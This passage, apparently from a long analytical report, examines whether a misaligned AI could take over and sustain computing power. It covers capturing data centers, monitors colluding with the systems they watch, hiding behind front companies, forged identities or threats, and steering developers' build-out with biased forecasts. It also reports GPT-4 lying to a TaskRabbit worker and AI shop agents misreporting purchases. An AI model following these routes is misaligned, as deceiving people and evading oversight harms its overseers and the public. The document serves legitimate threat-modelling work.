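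An AI takeover of existing computers becomes more plausible as companies hand over more of their research to AI. If AI systems choose the experiments, run them and write the reports, fewer people know what the chips should be doing. A company could use other AIs to watch them, but Karnofsky points out that this only helps if the monitors don't side with the systems they are watching. A separate developer's model might be a better monitor, and simple measurements of power and network traffic don't require trusting any model.

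Once staff discovered the problem, they could stop the affected jobs, disconnect the network or cut the power, but they might not do so quickly. Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, so a day without any of its compute would have cost it about $120 million. Managers might hesitate to lose that much over an ambiguous warning. They would hesitate less if they could shut down one site or one group of servers at a time. Even a full day's outage would cost little compared with the $36 billion it took to build Colossus 2.

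Karnofsky accepts that the threat of being switched off would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks they would try to set up a safe "headquarters" on property that human allies legally owned, and perhaps acquire enough weapons to make governments reluctant to attack it. Beyond taking control of computers, this plan depends heavily on how many people the AIs could win over and what they could do with machines in the physical world.

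### How long the machines would last

If people stopped maintaining a captured cluster, its chips would gradually fail. With a constant failure rate and no spare parts, the number still working after *t* years is

N(t) = N0 × e^(−ft)

where N0 is the number at the start, *f* is the yearly failure rate and *e* is about 2.718. There is no agreed value for *f*. Epoch AI notes only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that the exact figures are controversial. If the average life of a chip is *L* years, then *f* is 1/L. The table shows what would happen to a million chips with an average life of three, five or ten years.

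| Average life | Yearly failure rate | Working after 1 year | Working after 3 years | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 905,000 | 741,000 | 6.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 819,000 | 549,000 | 3.5 years |
| 3 years | 0.33 | 717,000 | 368,000 | 2.1 years |

Even with the shortest of these lifespans, an AI would still have most of its chips after a year or two. If chip failures were the only problem, an unmaintained cluster would fail slowly.

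The losses would be larger if one broken chip put a whole server out of action. A server with eight chips would then fail at eight times the rate of a single chip, so with an average chip life of ten years, only 45% of the servers would still work after a year. Software can often leave out the faulty chip and keep the other seven running, so the real losses would probably fall between these two cases. With nobody to move parts between servers, the AI could not combine two broken machines into a working one.

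Chip failures would disrupt training more than inference. With a million chips and an annual failure rate of 10%, about 100,000 would fail in a year, or one every five minutes. When a chip running a copy of a finished model fails, the AI loses that copy and can start another elsewhere. In a large training run, one failure can interrupt all the chips. Developers save their progress often and keep spare servers ready, but an AI with no repair crew would eventually run out of spares.

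A captured cluster would also fall behind as everyone else expanded. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a site that adds no capacity loses more than 60% of its share in the first year, even if no chips break. To stay at the frontier, the AI would have to keep capturing new sites, and the owners would be more alert each time.

### Cooling, power and network faults

The equipment around the chips would probably cause trouble sooner. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a gigawatt site has to remove about a gigawatt of heat, which is as much power as a large power station generates. If the pumps stop, the chips shut themselves down within minutes to avoid damage. Filters clog, seals leak, and cooling towers need a steady supply of treated water.

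Spare cooling capacity can disappear quickly without servicing. Suppose a site has 50 chillers and needs 45 of them, and that each unserviced chiller breaks down after two years on average. At first about 25 would fail per year, so the five spares would be gone after about two and a half months, and the AI would have to start switching off chips. After a year only about 30 chillers would still work, enough to cool two-thirds of the servers. If chips last ten years on average, about 90% of them would still work by then, but many would have to stay off for lack of cooling.

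Some faults can shut down a whole site at once. A large transformer can fail, a pipe can burst over the switchgear, or a digger can cut the site's network cables. Good sites have a second power feed and a second network route, but someone has to repair the first before the second fails too. If unrepaired faults like these would shut down a site once a year on average, the site would have a 37% chance of running for a full year without a repair crew, and a 14% chance of running for two. The once-a-year failure rate is only illustrative, and would be lower at a well-designed site and higher at one with a lot of temporary equipment.

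The power supply also depends on people outside the site. Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, and line crews repair the damage after storms. Even a site with its own turbines needs gas and mechanics. Any of these suppliers could cut the site off once they knew what was happening, or over an unpaid bill. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a constant gigawatt costs about $440 million a year.

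An AI might reduce the strain by running the chips more slowly or by shutting down part of the site and keeping it in reserve. It would then last longer but have less compute. Spreading across several sites would protect it against a local fault, though each site would still need maintenance.

Secret capture avoids these problems because the staff would keep replacing parts and the power company would keep supplying electricity to what they believed was an ordinary data center. Open capture gives the AI more compute, but the staff and the power company might stop helping. The AI would then have to persuade, pay or threaten enough people to keep the site running, or have robots that could do the work. Taking over existing computers would save an AI the years it takes to build new ones, but it would still need operators, power suppliers and repair crews for as long as it used them.

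## Could an AI get human firms to build for it?

Thousands of people already build data centers for whoever pays them. An AI that could get them to work for it would need neither robots nor a way into someone else's computers. This is *direction*, and how plausible it is depends on what those people know. They might knowingly agree to work for an AI, or the AI might deceive them about who the client is or force them with threats. A developer might also build more capacity for its own models as part of its normal business, without any prompting from the AI.

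### Partners, false clients and threats

An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't own land, sign a contract or hold a permit in its own name. A person or a company would have to do these things for it, even if everyone involved knew about the AI. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, faced this problem on a small scale in 2026 when it had an agent open a shop. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the founders helped with the lease and with permits, which the agent sometimes struggled with.

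For a gigawatt site, the partners would also need about $38 billion at Epoch AI's flat rate, nearly as much as Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2026. They could borrow much of it, but a lender would want to know who had promised to pay for the computing and what income they would pay from. Partners with good answers might get the loan, since companies are free to take advice from an AI. Trust is probably harder to get than money, because the partners would know that the AI was acting against its developer's wishes, and the AI would know that the partners owned the building and could switch it off. A government trying to overtake a rival might accept such a deal more readily than a company would.

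If the AI hid its role, it would need a convincing identity. Small steps are getting easier. Meow, a business banking provider, has announced a service that lets a software agent open and run a company's bank account. But American banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company, so the AI would need a stolen identity or someone to act as a front. On a large project, many other parties would also check the client. Contractors want proof that they will be paid, sellers of scarce chips choose their customers, and the Texas grid operator asks who owns the site. The AI's cover story would have to satisfy all of them for two years or more.

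AI models have lied to get help before, though only with small tasks. In a test before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker only had to believe the lie for a few minutes and had almost nothing at stake.

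AI also makes documents easier to forge, but banks and suppliers can use AI to check them. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead to make a request look official, but Vendo rejected it.

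To threaten people, an AI would need leverage, such as stolen secrets or control of a company's computer systems. Threats might work on one official who can issue a permit or one manager who can approve an order. They are much less likely to work on a building site, where thousands of people come and go for two years and any of them could call the police. An AI that could coerce that many people without being stopped would already have a great deal of power.

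### Developers that are building already

The AI avoids nearly all of these obstacles if its own developer wants more computing power. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

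At $38 billion per gigawatt, $725 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts of IT power. Not all of the money goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run ordinary computing services. But half of it would still pay for nine or ten sites the size of Colossus 2, including the electricians, chips and turbines that a rogue AI would otherwise have to obtain for itself.

The client is a real firm with a long credit history, and it answers the banks and the grid operator truthfully, so the AI needs no money, false name or front company of its own. Outside checks cover whether the firm can pay, how much power the site will draw and what its generators will emit. A county board that approves a data center doesn't ask whether the models that will run there share their developer's goals, and it would have no way to find out.

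An AI could also influence data center plans. Companies use AI systems to forecast demand, compare sites and write software for running data centers. A model trying to get more compute could make optimistic forecasts, or favor designs that need few staff and give software more control. Reviewers might struggle to tell this from ordinary bad advice. But the model may not need to do this, because its developer is already buying equipment as fast as it can get it.

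The developer would still control the new site, so the AI would have to overcome the difficulties of capturing it. Lead times limit how soon an AI could get capacity that nobody else was planning to build, but they don't protect against an AI that waits for people to build what they already want and then takes it over.

### An AI in charge of a shop

The best evidence on whether AI systems can manage people and money comes from small shops. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of one in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the aim as learning how AI models might run things in the real economy. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, and the model had to keep it stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Anthropic reported that employees talked the model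 into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made another agent, "Seymour Cash", the shopkeeper's chief executive. The news site The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but calls the results mixed. Andon Labs had seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000 by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated one of the startup's machines into giving away everything it had.

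Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that the office machine had improved so much that he doubted humans could do much better. He sells this kind of system, but he admits that the agents do worse as a business gets more complicated. The company's next two experiments support the latter claim.

The first was Andon Market, the San Francisco shop. The founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on Yelp, as Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* describes, and it interviewed and hired two people to work there.

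The AI store manager forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, though it got one employee to come in at the last minute. It had not told applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI. According to a press headline in the OECD's incident record *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), the agent also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The record attributes this to a system error.

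Luna's first dismissal of a worker still depended on people. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no formal action, and it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. In *On Running a Real Business*, an account written in Luna's voice, Luna denies that engineers are secretly running things. But Andon Labs signed the lease, employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

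After about five months, $60,000 of the $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. The AI, Luna, kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still thought Luna was a decent manager, particularly when staff needed time off.

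Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* credits Mona with negotiating supplier contracts and hiring staff, and Petersson says the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. The finances look weaker than that title suggests. Futurism, citing the Associated Press, reports sales of $5,700 since mid-April, with more than $16,000 of the $21,000 budget spent. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

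Agents can also hire people for single errands. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, people list their skills and hourly rates, and software agents can book them. A service like this could help a false client, for example by supplying someone to collect a package or attend a meeting. But a contractor committing thousands of workers has to trust the client for much longer than someone doing one errand.

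### From a shop to a data center

At Epoch AI's flat rate, Luna's $100,000 would pay for 2.6 kilowatts of data center capacity, enough for one Nvidia GB200 processor. SpaceX's contract to supply Anthropic with computing is worth $1.25 billion a month, more than 160,000 times the shop's rent. Luna managed two people, while more than 5,600 worked at Abilene. None of these trials involved construction work beyond painting.

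Some of the failures would matter much more on a larger job. In the Fortune trial, Vendo received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event. On a data center, a transformer wrongly recorded as ordered could hold up the whole project for two years. It would be just as damaging if an AI running the construction forgot its own rules for months, as Luna did.

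But an AI client wouldn't have to run the construction itself. Companies that order a data center pay a developer, who hires a general contractor, who hires electrical and mechanical firms whose own managers schedule the workers. Any of these firms would question an order as unsuitable as eggs for a café without a stove. An AI that managed a shop poorly might therefore be an adequate client, provided it had the money and passed the checks. The shops are better evidence of how an AI would do if it tried to replace the managers.

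These results also come from particular models. Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Andon Labs' AI-run businesses went from a refrigerator to a staffed café in about a year. In September 2026 the company announced Pion, an agent meant to run any business, with access to email, phone and banking. It was still a research preview with a waiting list. Petersson guesses that an AI could replace people in running something like Walmart in two years. That seems optimistic, since his own shop has yet to make a profit.

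### Forethought's tenfold estimate

RetailWire reports that Andon Labs' founders think AI will probably replace the managers of manual workers before it replaces the workers, because robots are lagging behind. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expect the same order for the whole economy. In their first stage, *AI-directed human labor*, people still do the physical work while AI systems plan it and tell them how to do it.

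The workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch what each person did and give advice on the spot. The AI would also use the recordings to find better methods for whole factories and to coordinate large projects, changing the plan when work went faster or slower than expected. This needs smarter software but not better robots, so it could in principle spread quickly. Davidson and Hadshar expect the actual speed to depend mainly on regulation and people's willingness to adapt.

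They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, from three sources:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2× | In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
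| More manual workers | About 2× | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |

Multiplying the three figures gives 12, which the paper rounds to 10. The paper describes itself as a rough research note and these figures as uncertain. Using the ends of the ranges in the table instead gives 5 to 14.

Multiplying the gains is right only if they are separate, and the first two probably overlap. Some firms are more productive because they have better workers, so raising all workers to the level of the best would already achieve part of the gain that the firm figure measures. If the firm figure included all of the gain from better workers, the total would be 3 × 2, or 6. Good firms also tend to have better equipment, which an AI can't supply through advice. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by using firms two standard deviations above the average instead of three.

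Doubling the number of workers doesn't double output either if they have to share the same machines. Economists often describe this with a formula such as

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where *K* is the stock of equipment, *L* is the amount of labor and *A* is how well firms use both. The exponents are conventional values for a whole economy. If workers become twice as productive and twice as numerous, *L* rises fourfold, but output rises only by 4^0.6, or 2.3 times. With the threefold gain from better-run firms, the total is 6.9. Industries that depend heavily on machines would gain less.

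The estimate could also be too low. The studies compare people who do similar jobs in the same country, and the gap between an untrained worker in a poor country and an expert in a rich one is much larger. An AI might also find methods that no current firm uses. Dwarkesh argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI firms will improve faster than human ones because millions of copies can perfectly pass on what they learn. On building sites, a fix one crew finds in the morning could reach every other crew by the afternoon.

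### Why fabs would gain less

The threefold gain comes from bringing ordinary firms closer to the best ones. That may be a reasonable guess for house builders or furniture makers, but the makers of AI chips are already the best firms in their industry. TSMC has no better-run rival to catch up with, and ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. An AI could still improve these companies, but we can't tell by how much from a comparison of average firms with good ones.

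Fabs also depend more on machines than on workers, so doubling the workforce would do little to raise output. The Samsung engineer's estimate that AI would make chip capacity grow 20 to 30% faster has problems too, but it is a better starting point for chips than the tenfold figure because it is about the chip industry.

Electrical equipment is a more promising case. Workers wind large transformers mostly by hand, so coaching and better planning could raise output considerably, at least until the factory ran short of steel cores or drying ovens. Construction could gain the most because it depends on many workers in ordinary trades, though official approvals would still take just as long.

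### Coaching by phone

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagined a very rich company with a superintelligent AI paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. These workers, whom he calls "moist robots", wouldn't need to know anything about construction. The AI would watch through each person's phone, explain which part went where, and correct mistakes as they happened.

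He thinks this would be much faster than today's construction boom. He notes that the computing power AI companies use for training has roughly tripled each year under ordinary peacetime management, and a wartime economy directed by a superintelligence should do substantially better. The company would later use what it built to make robots, and he expects the number of robots factories can produce to be a tighter limit than the skill of the AI controlling them.

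There is some precedent for building quickly with inexperienced workers. In the Second World War, American shipyards trained large numbers of them to assemble Liberty cargo ships from prefabricated sections. The first ship took about eight months, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. But the yards were all building the same ship, and the government first had to supply the shipyards and the steel. This approach suits the identical buildings of a data center campus quite well, but not a new chip process.

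Coaching by an AI would help most with the shortage of construction workers. Electricians spend much of their four- or five-year apprenticeship learning what to do in different situations, and an AI could tell a beginner what to do as each situation came up. Beginners would still need practice to develop manual skill, and a mistake at high voltage can kill someone. Texas also requires licensed electricians for much of this work, so the state would have to change its rules or let one licensed electrician supervise many coached workers.

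The AI would also have to understand what it sees on the site. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a coaster, so it isn't ready to guide anyone through wiring a switchboard. Kokotajlo is describing a far more capable system, and his argument doesn't depend on what Luna can do. But even that system couldn't pass on the tacit knowledge of fab workers until they had cooperated and it had learned from them.

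Cooperation could be a problem on ordinary sites too. Luna's clerk sometimes ignores its instructions when he thinks staying on the sales floor is more important. Lee doubts that people would put up with taking orders through an earpiece. But high pay might be enough for a two-year construction job, and many people would find the arrangement no stranger than taking orders from a delivery app. Some governments could also order people to take part. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of rapid industrial growth.

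### Queues and fixed steps

Even a tenfold rise in output wouldn't make every lead time ten times shorter. A lead time has two parts: the wait until a factory starts on the order, and the time it takes to make the thing. The first is roughly

waiting time = orders ahead in the queue ÷ output per year

GE Vernova's backlog of gas turbines amounted to about four years of production. With ten times the output, the wait would be less than five months. Much of the delay for turbines and transformers comes from such backlogs, so higher output could shorten it considerably. But the foundries that cast the turbine blades would have to expand first.

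Higher output does little to shorten the second part. Assembling an EUV machine, processing a wafer and waiting for concrete to harden would take about as long under an AI's direction as under a human manager's.

Directing human firms therefore answers only part of the sceptical argument. An AI with willing or deceived workers doesn't need robots for as long as those people keep working, but it still can't get a new site built much sooner than a well-organised company could. Even with rented turbines, the Texas campus would take about two years, and better management would probably not save most of that time. The work also depends throughout on the consent of thousands of people, and any of the firms involved could stop if it learned who the client was.

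An AI has less time to wait for new data centers if its developer is already building them, because part of the lead time has passed. For example, crews have started on the next Stargate campuses, and they would finish on the same dates whether or not a model helped.

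## What it would take to do without people

An AI that relies on human workers can lose them, whether or not they know who they are working for. It could remove that risk only with machines that do everything those workers do, from mining raw materials to repairing power lines. Informed people's estimates of when such machines could take over the work differ by decades.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems *self-sufficient* if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the physical things it relies on: the chips, the industries that make and power them, and robots able to build and maintain those industries.

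This test is stricter than asking what an AI can do. Suppose an AI could run every mine, fab and power plant through robots, but companies still had people doing the physical work at the power plants. If those people died, the AI would have to build robots and get them to the plants before the grid failed, and it might run out of time. To pass the test, AI systems must already be at work throughout the supply chain, with machines they can operate at each point.

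Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage of the definition. Once AI can do all the work, she expects the AI industry to use it widely within a couple of years. She argues that AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and that they could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to follow. Her argument is persuasive for AI developers and chip designers, but less so for electricity, where a governor's letter was enough to stop new connections in Texas. Fab operators would also want months of tests before trusting a robot with their most expensive machines.

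Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace power equipment, buildings and chips. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, make wafers, print chips on them, and build new data centers and power plants. Over longer periods, they would need new sources of energy and materials as the old ones ran short, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. A captured data center that ran for a year or two without maintenance would fall far short of meeting these needs.

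An AI takeover could happen before AI systems were self-sufficient. Cotra thinks they could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did important physical jobs. But she points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. Cotra defines each by comparing what a sector of the economy produces now with what it would produce without people or without AIs.

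| Threshold | Condition | What it means for AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output without people is above zero | Machines alone could still make some chips and power them |
| Parity | Output without people is higher than output without AIs | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output without people is higher than output with them | People only slow things down |

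According to Cotra, no major sector has ever reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, ploughs and combine harvesters would stand idle, farms would produce nothing, and people would starve as surely as they would have in the year 1000. Cotra thinks that going back to medieval methods, without modern machines, would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The losses from removing people and from removing machines add up to more than 100% because each makes the other productive.

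Chess is her example of supremacy. A computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than one with a human partner, because the partner can at best defer to the computer on every move.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, fabs, the makers of fab equipment, power plants and everything else that AI systems need in order to run. Adequacy in AI production comes close to self-sufficiency, but the pace matters too. Suppose machines alone could make new chips equal to 1% of the existing stock each year, and chips last five years on average. The stock would then shrink until yearly failures matched yearly output:

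final stock = yearly output × average life = 1% × 5 = 5% of the original stock

A population of that size might last a long time if the AIs could also replace their robots and power plants. But it would not grow, and Cotra's definition requires growth until the AIs approach physical limits.

She expects AI research to cross the thresholds first. She would not be totally shocked if it had already reached adequacy, and she expects it to do so within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then depend mainly on getting AI into enough places and making enough machines for it to operate.

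In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares her median dates for parity with his own.

| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

Greenblatt's production milestone is harder, because it also requires parity in everything needed to win wars.

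Cotra's two medians are about two and a half years apart, but the typical wait between the milestones should be shorter than that, because each step has some chance of taking very long. Suppose research parity takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability, and production parity takes a further 1, 2 or 6 years. Each delay has a median of 2 years, but the nine equally likely totals have a median of 7. The median dates therefore fall at years 2 and 7, which are 5 years apart. Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. His median dates for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years between them.

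### Cotra and Lee on robots

Timothy Lee thinks production will take far longer. In his exchange with Cotra, he gave self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra's ten years run to early 2036, and she thinks it might take only five. Their views on intelligence are closer than their forecasts, since Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough robot bodies. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

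Hands are one of Lee's reasons. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Lee says dancing is easier for a robot than handling objects. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. She would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* finds that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Either bad brains or bad bodies could explain this. One test would be to have a skilled technician operate a robot remotely. If the technician could do the job, the robot's hands would be good enough. Lee also concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had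 fitted machines with bigger knobs.

Durability is harder to work around. Lee describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate the trend if the production of good robots doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once production is under way, but he sees repair as a separate problem.

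Repair would be a bigger burden for a self-sufficient AI than for a company, because the robots would have to fix each other. The share of their working time left for everything else is

1 − (robot hours per repair ÷ working hours between breakdowns)

If a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labor, including making the parts, a fifth of the robots' labor goes to repairs. If each repair took 100 hours, the robots could only keep each other running. More durable designs and quicker repairs would both reduce the labor spent on repairs, though Cotra didn't answer the point about repair directly.

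Lee also wonders whether steel and plastic can ever match a body that heals its own cuts. He notes that airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build one that lands on a branch. Cotra replies that AI might skip humanoid robots, and that superintelligent systems could instead direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Measured lead times don't help much in judging this route, because nobody has made the machines it depends on.

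Even good robots might leave some work to people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest. A machine bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry parts to it. He recalls that the software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining tasks. She compares this to intellectual work, where specialized programs first took over arithmetic and chess, and language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

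Her comparison is about what robots will be able to do, while Lee's argument is largely about what companies will find worth buying. His point counts under Cotra's definition even if she is right about the technology. A company that kept people for the last 1% because they were cheaper would delay self-sufficiency as much as one that had no choice. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would change his mind.

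The work left for people is also spread over many places. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile to do what its machines can't, and others have to climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. Cotra had suggested that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did nearly everything. Lee thought that thousands could not cover all the places, and Cotra's only answer was the general-purpose robot, which would need to be at every site. But an AI population could abandon many of these places. It would still need copper, but it could work fewer mines, and it would not need cables to people's homes.

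Lee's forecast is also long because of his doubts about tacit knowledge in fabs. Cotra's reply again depends on how well AI learns.

### Fast software and slow hardware

Lee and Cotra have both made forecasts that turned out wrong, and each one's mistake supports their current view. Six years before the exchange, Lee wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labor and thin profits held them back. Cotra, in contrast, underestimated progress in software. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks, a model reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her software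 forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Automation of cognitive work has advanced further since then. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as assistants. These findings are good evidence that AI speeds up research, but they don't show that AI research has reached adequacy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

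Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's parity in AI research, which her median forecast puts about three years later. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the same forecasters as giving a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

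Others think such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that performance on benchmarks and in real work might differ because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other people and may change along the way.

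If Cotra is right that brains are the main obstacle, faster AI research brings self-sufficiency closer. But if Lee is right that the main obstacle is bodies, an AI that could do all the world's office work would help design better robots but would still have to wait for factories to make them.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help occasionally, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. The number of people still needed would then matter more than the date when AI systems become fully self-sufficient.

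An AI that needs tens of millions of workers also needs most of an economy, because those workers depend on farmers, doctors and builders, who would have to cooperate as well. Paying 20 million people $50,000 a year would cost $1 trillion a year. If the AI needed only a thousand people, paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $1 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs in a month. That workforce would be less than a fifth the size of the one on the Abilene campus at its busiest, and its food for ten years would fit in a warehouse.

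People's refusal to cooperate also protects much less against an AI that needs so few of them. A thousand is about one in eight million of the world's population. Cotra thinks that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced people becomes a serious concern in takeover scenarios. The sceptical argument assumes that people would not do the work for an AI. That assumption is much safer for tens of millions of people than for every possible group of a thousand.

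The need for specialized skills could make the smaller number harder to reach. If the thousand had to include experts on EUV machines, the AI would have few candidates to choose from, and each would be in a strong position to bargain or walk away. But if it could coach anyone through the work, it could replace people who refused. Cotra therefore wants to know both how many workers would remain and how much expertise they would need.

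She has called for someone to map the whole supply chain, recording what people and robots do at each stage, and to track the number of people over time. The count would depend on how many AIs the supply chain had to support and whether they only had to survive or also had to grow. It would also have to include indirect work. Economists calculate this with *input-output* tables, which record how much of each product goes into making every other product:

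people = *l* × (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ × *d*

Here *d* is the yearly need for final products such as chips, *A* holds the amounts of each product that go into the others, *I* is the identity matrix and *l* is the number of workers per unit of each product.

A small example shows how the indirect work adds up. Suppose the AIs need $100 million worth of chips a year. Each dollar of chips takes 30 cents of machines to make, and each dollar of machines takes 10 cents of chips. Industry then has to produce about $103 million of chips and $31 million of machines. With two workers per million dollars of chips and five per million dollars of machines, that takes about 361 people, only 200 of whom make the $100 million of chips that go to the AIs.

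Averages like these can still be far too low for a small AI population. If a chemical plant with 200 workers sells 1% of its output to chipmakers, the average includes only two of them, but two people can't run the plant. Shift work raises the number further. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and in practice five. A thousand people could therefore staff about 200 such posts across all the world's mines, fabs, power plants and repair depots. The count also has to include the people who supply these workers, such as those who grow their food, unless the AI has stored enough.

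Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of people the chip industry employs. If machines take over 99% of the work on each chip and the industry then makes 100 times as many chips, it employs as many people as before. An AI attempting a takeover would need fewer people than the industry employs, because it could choose to operate on a small scale if few people were available.

### One missing part

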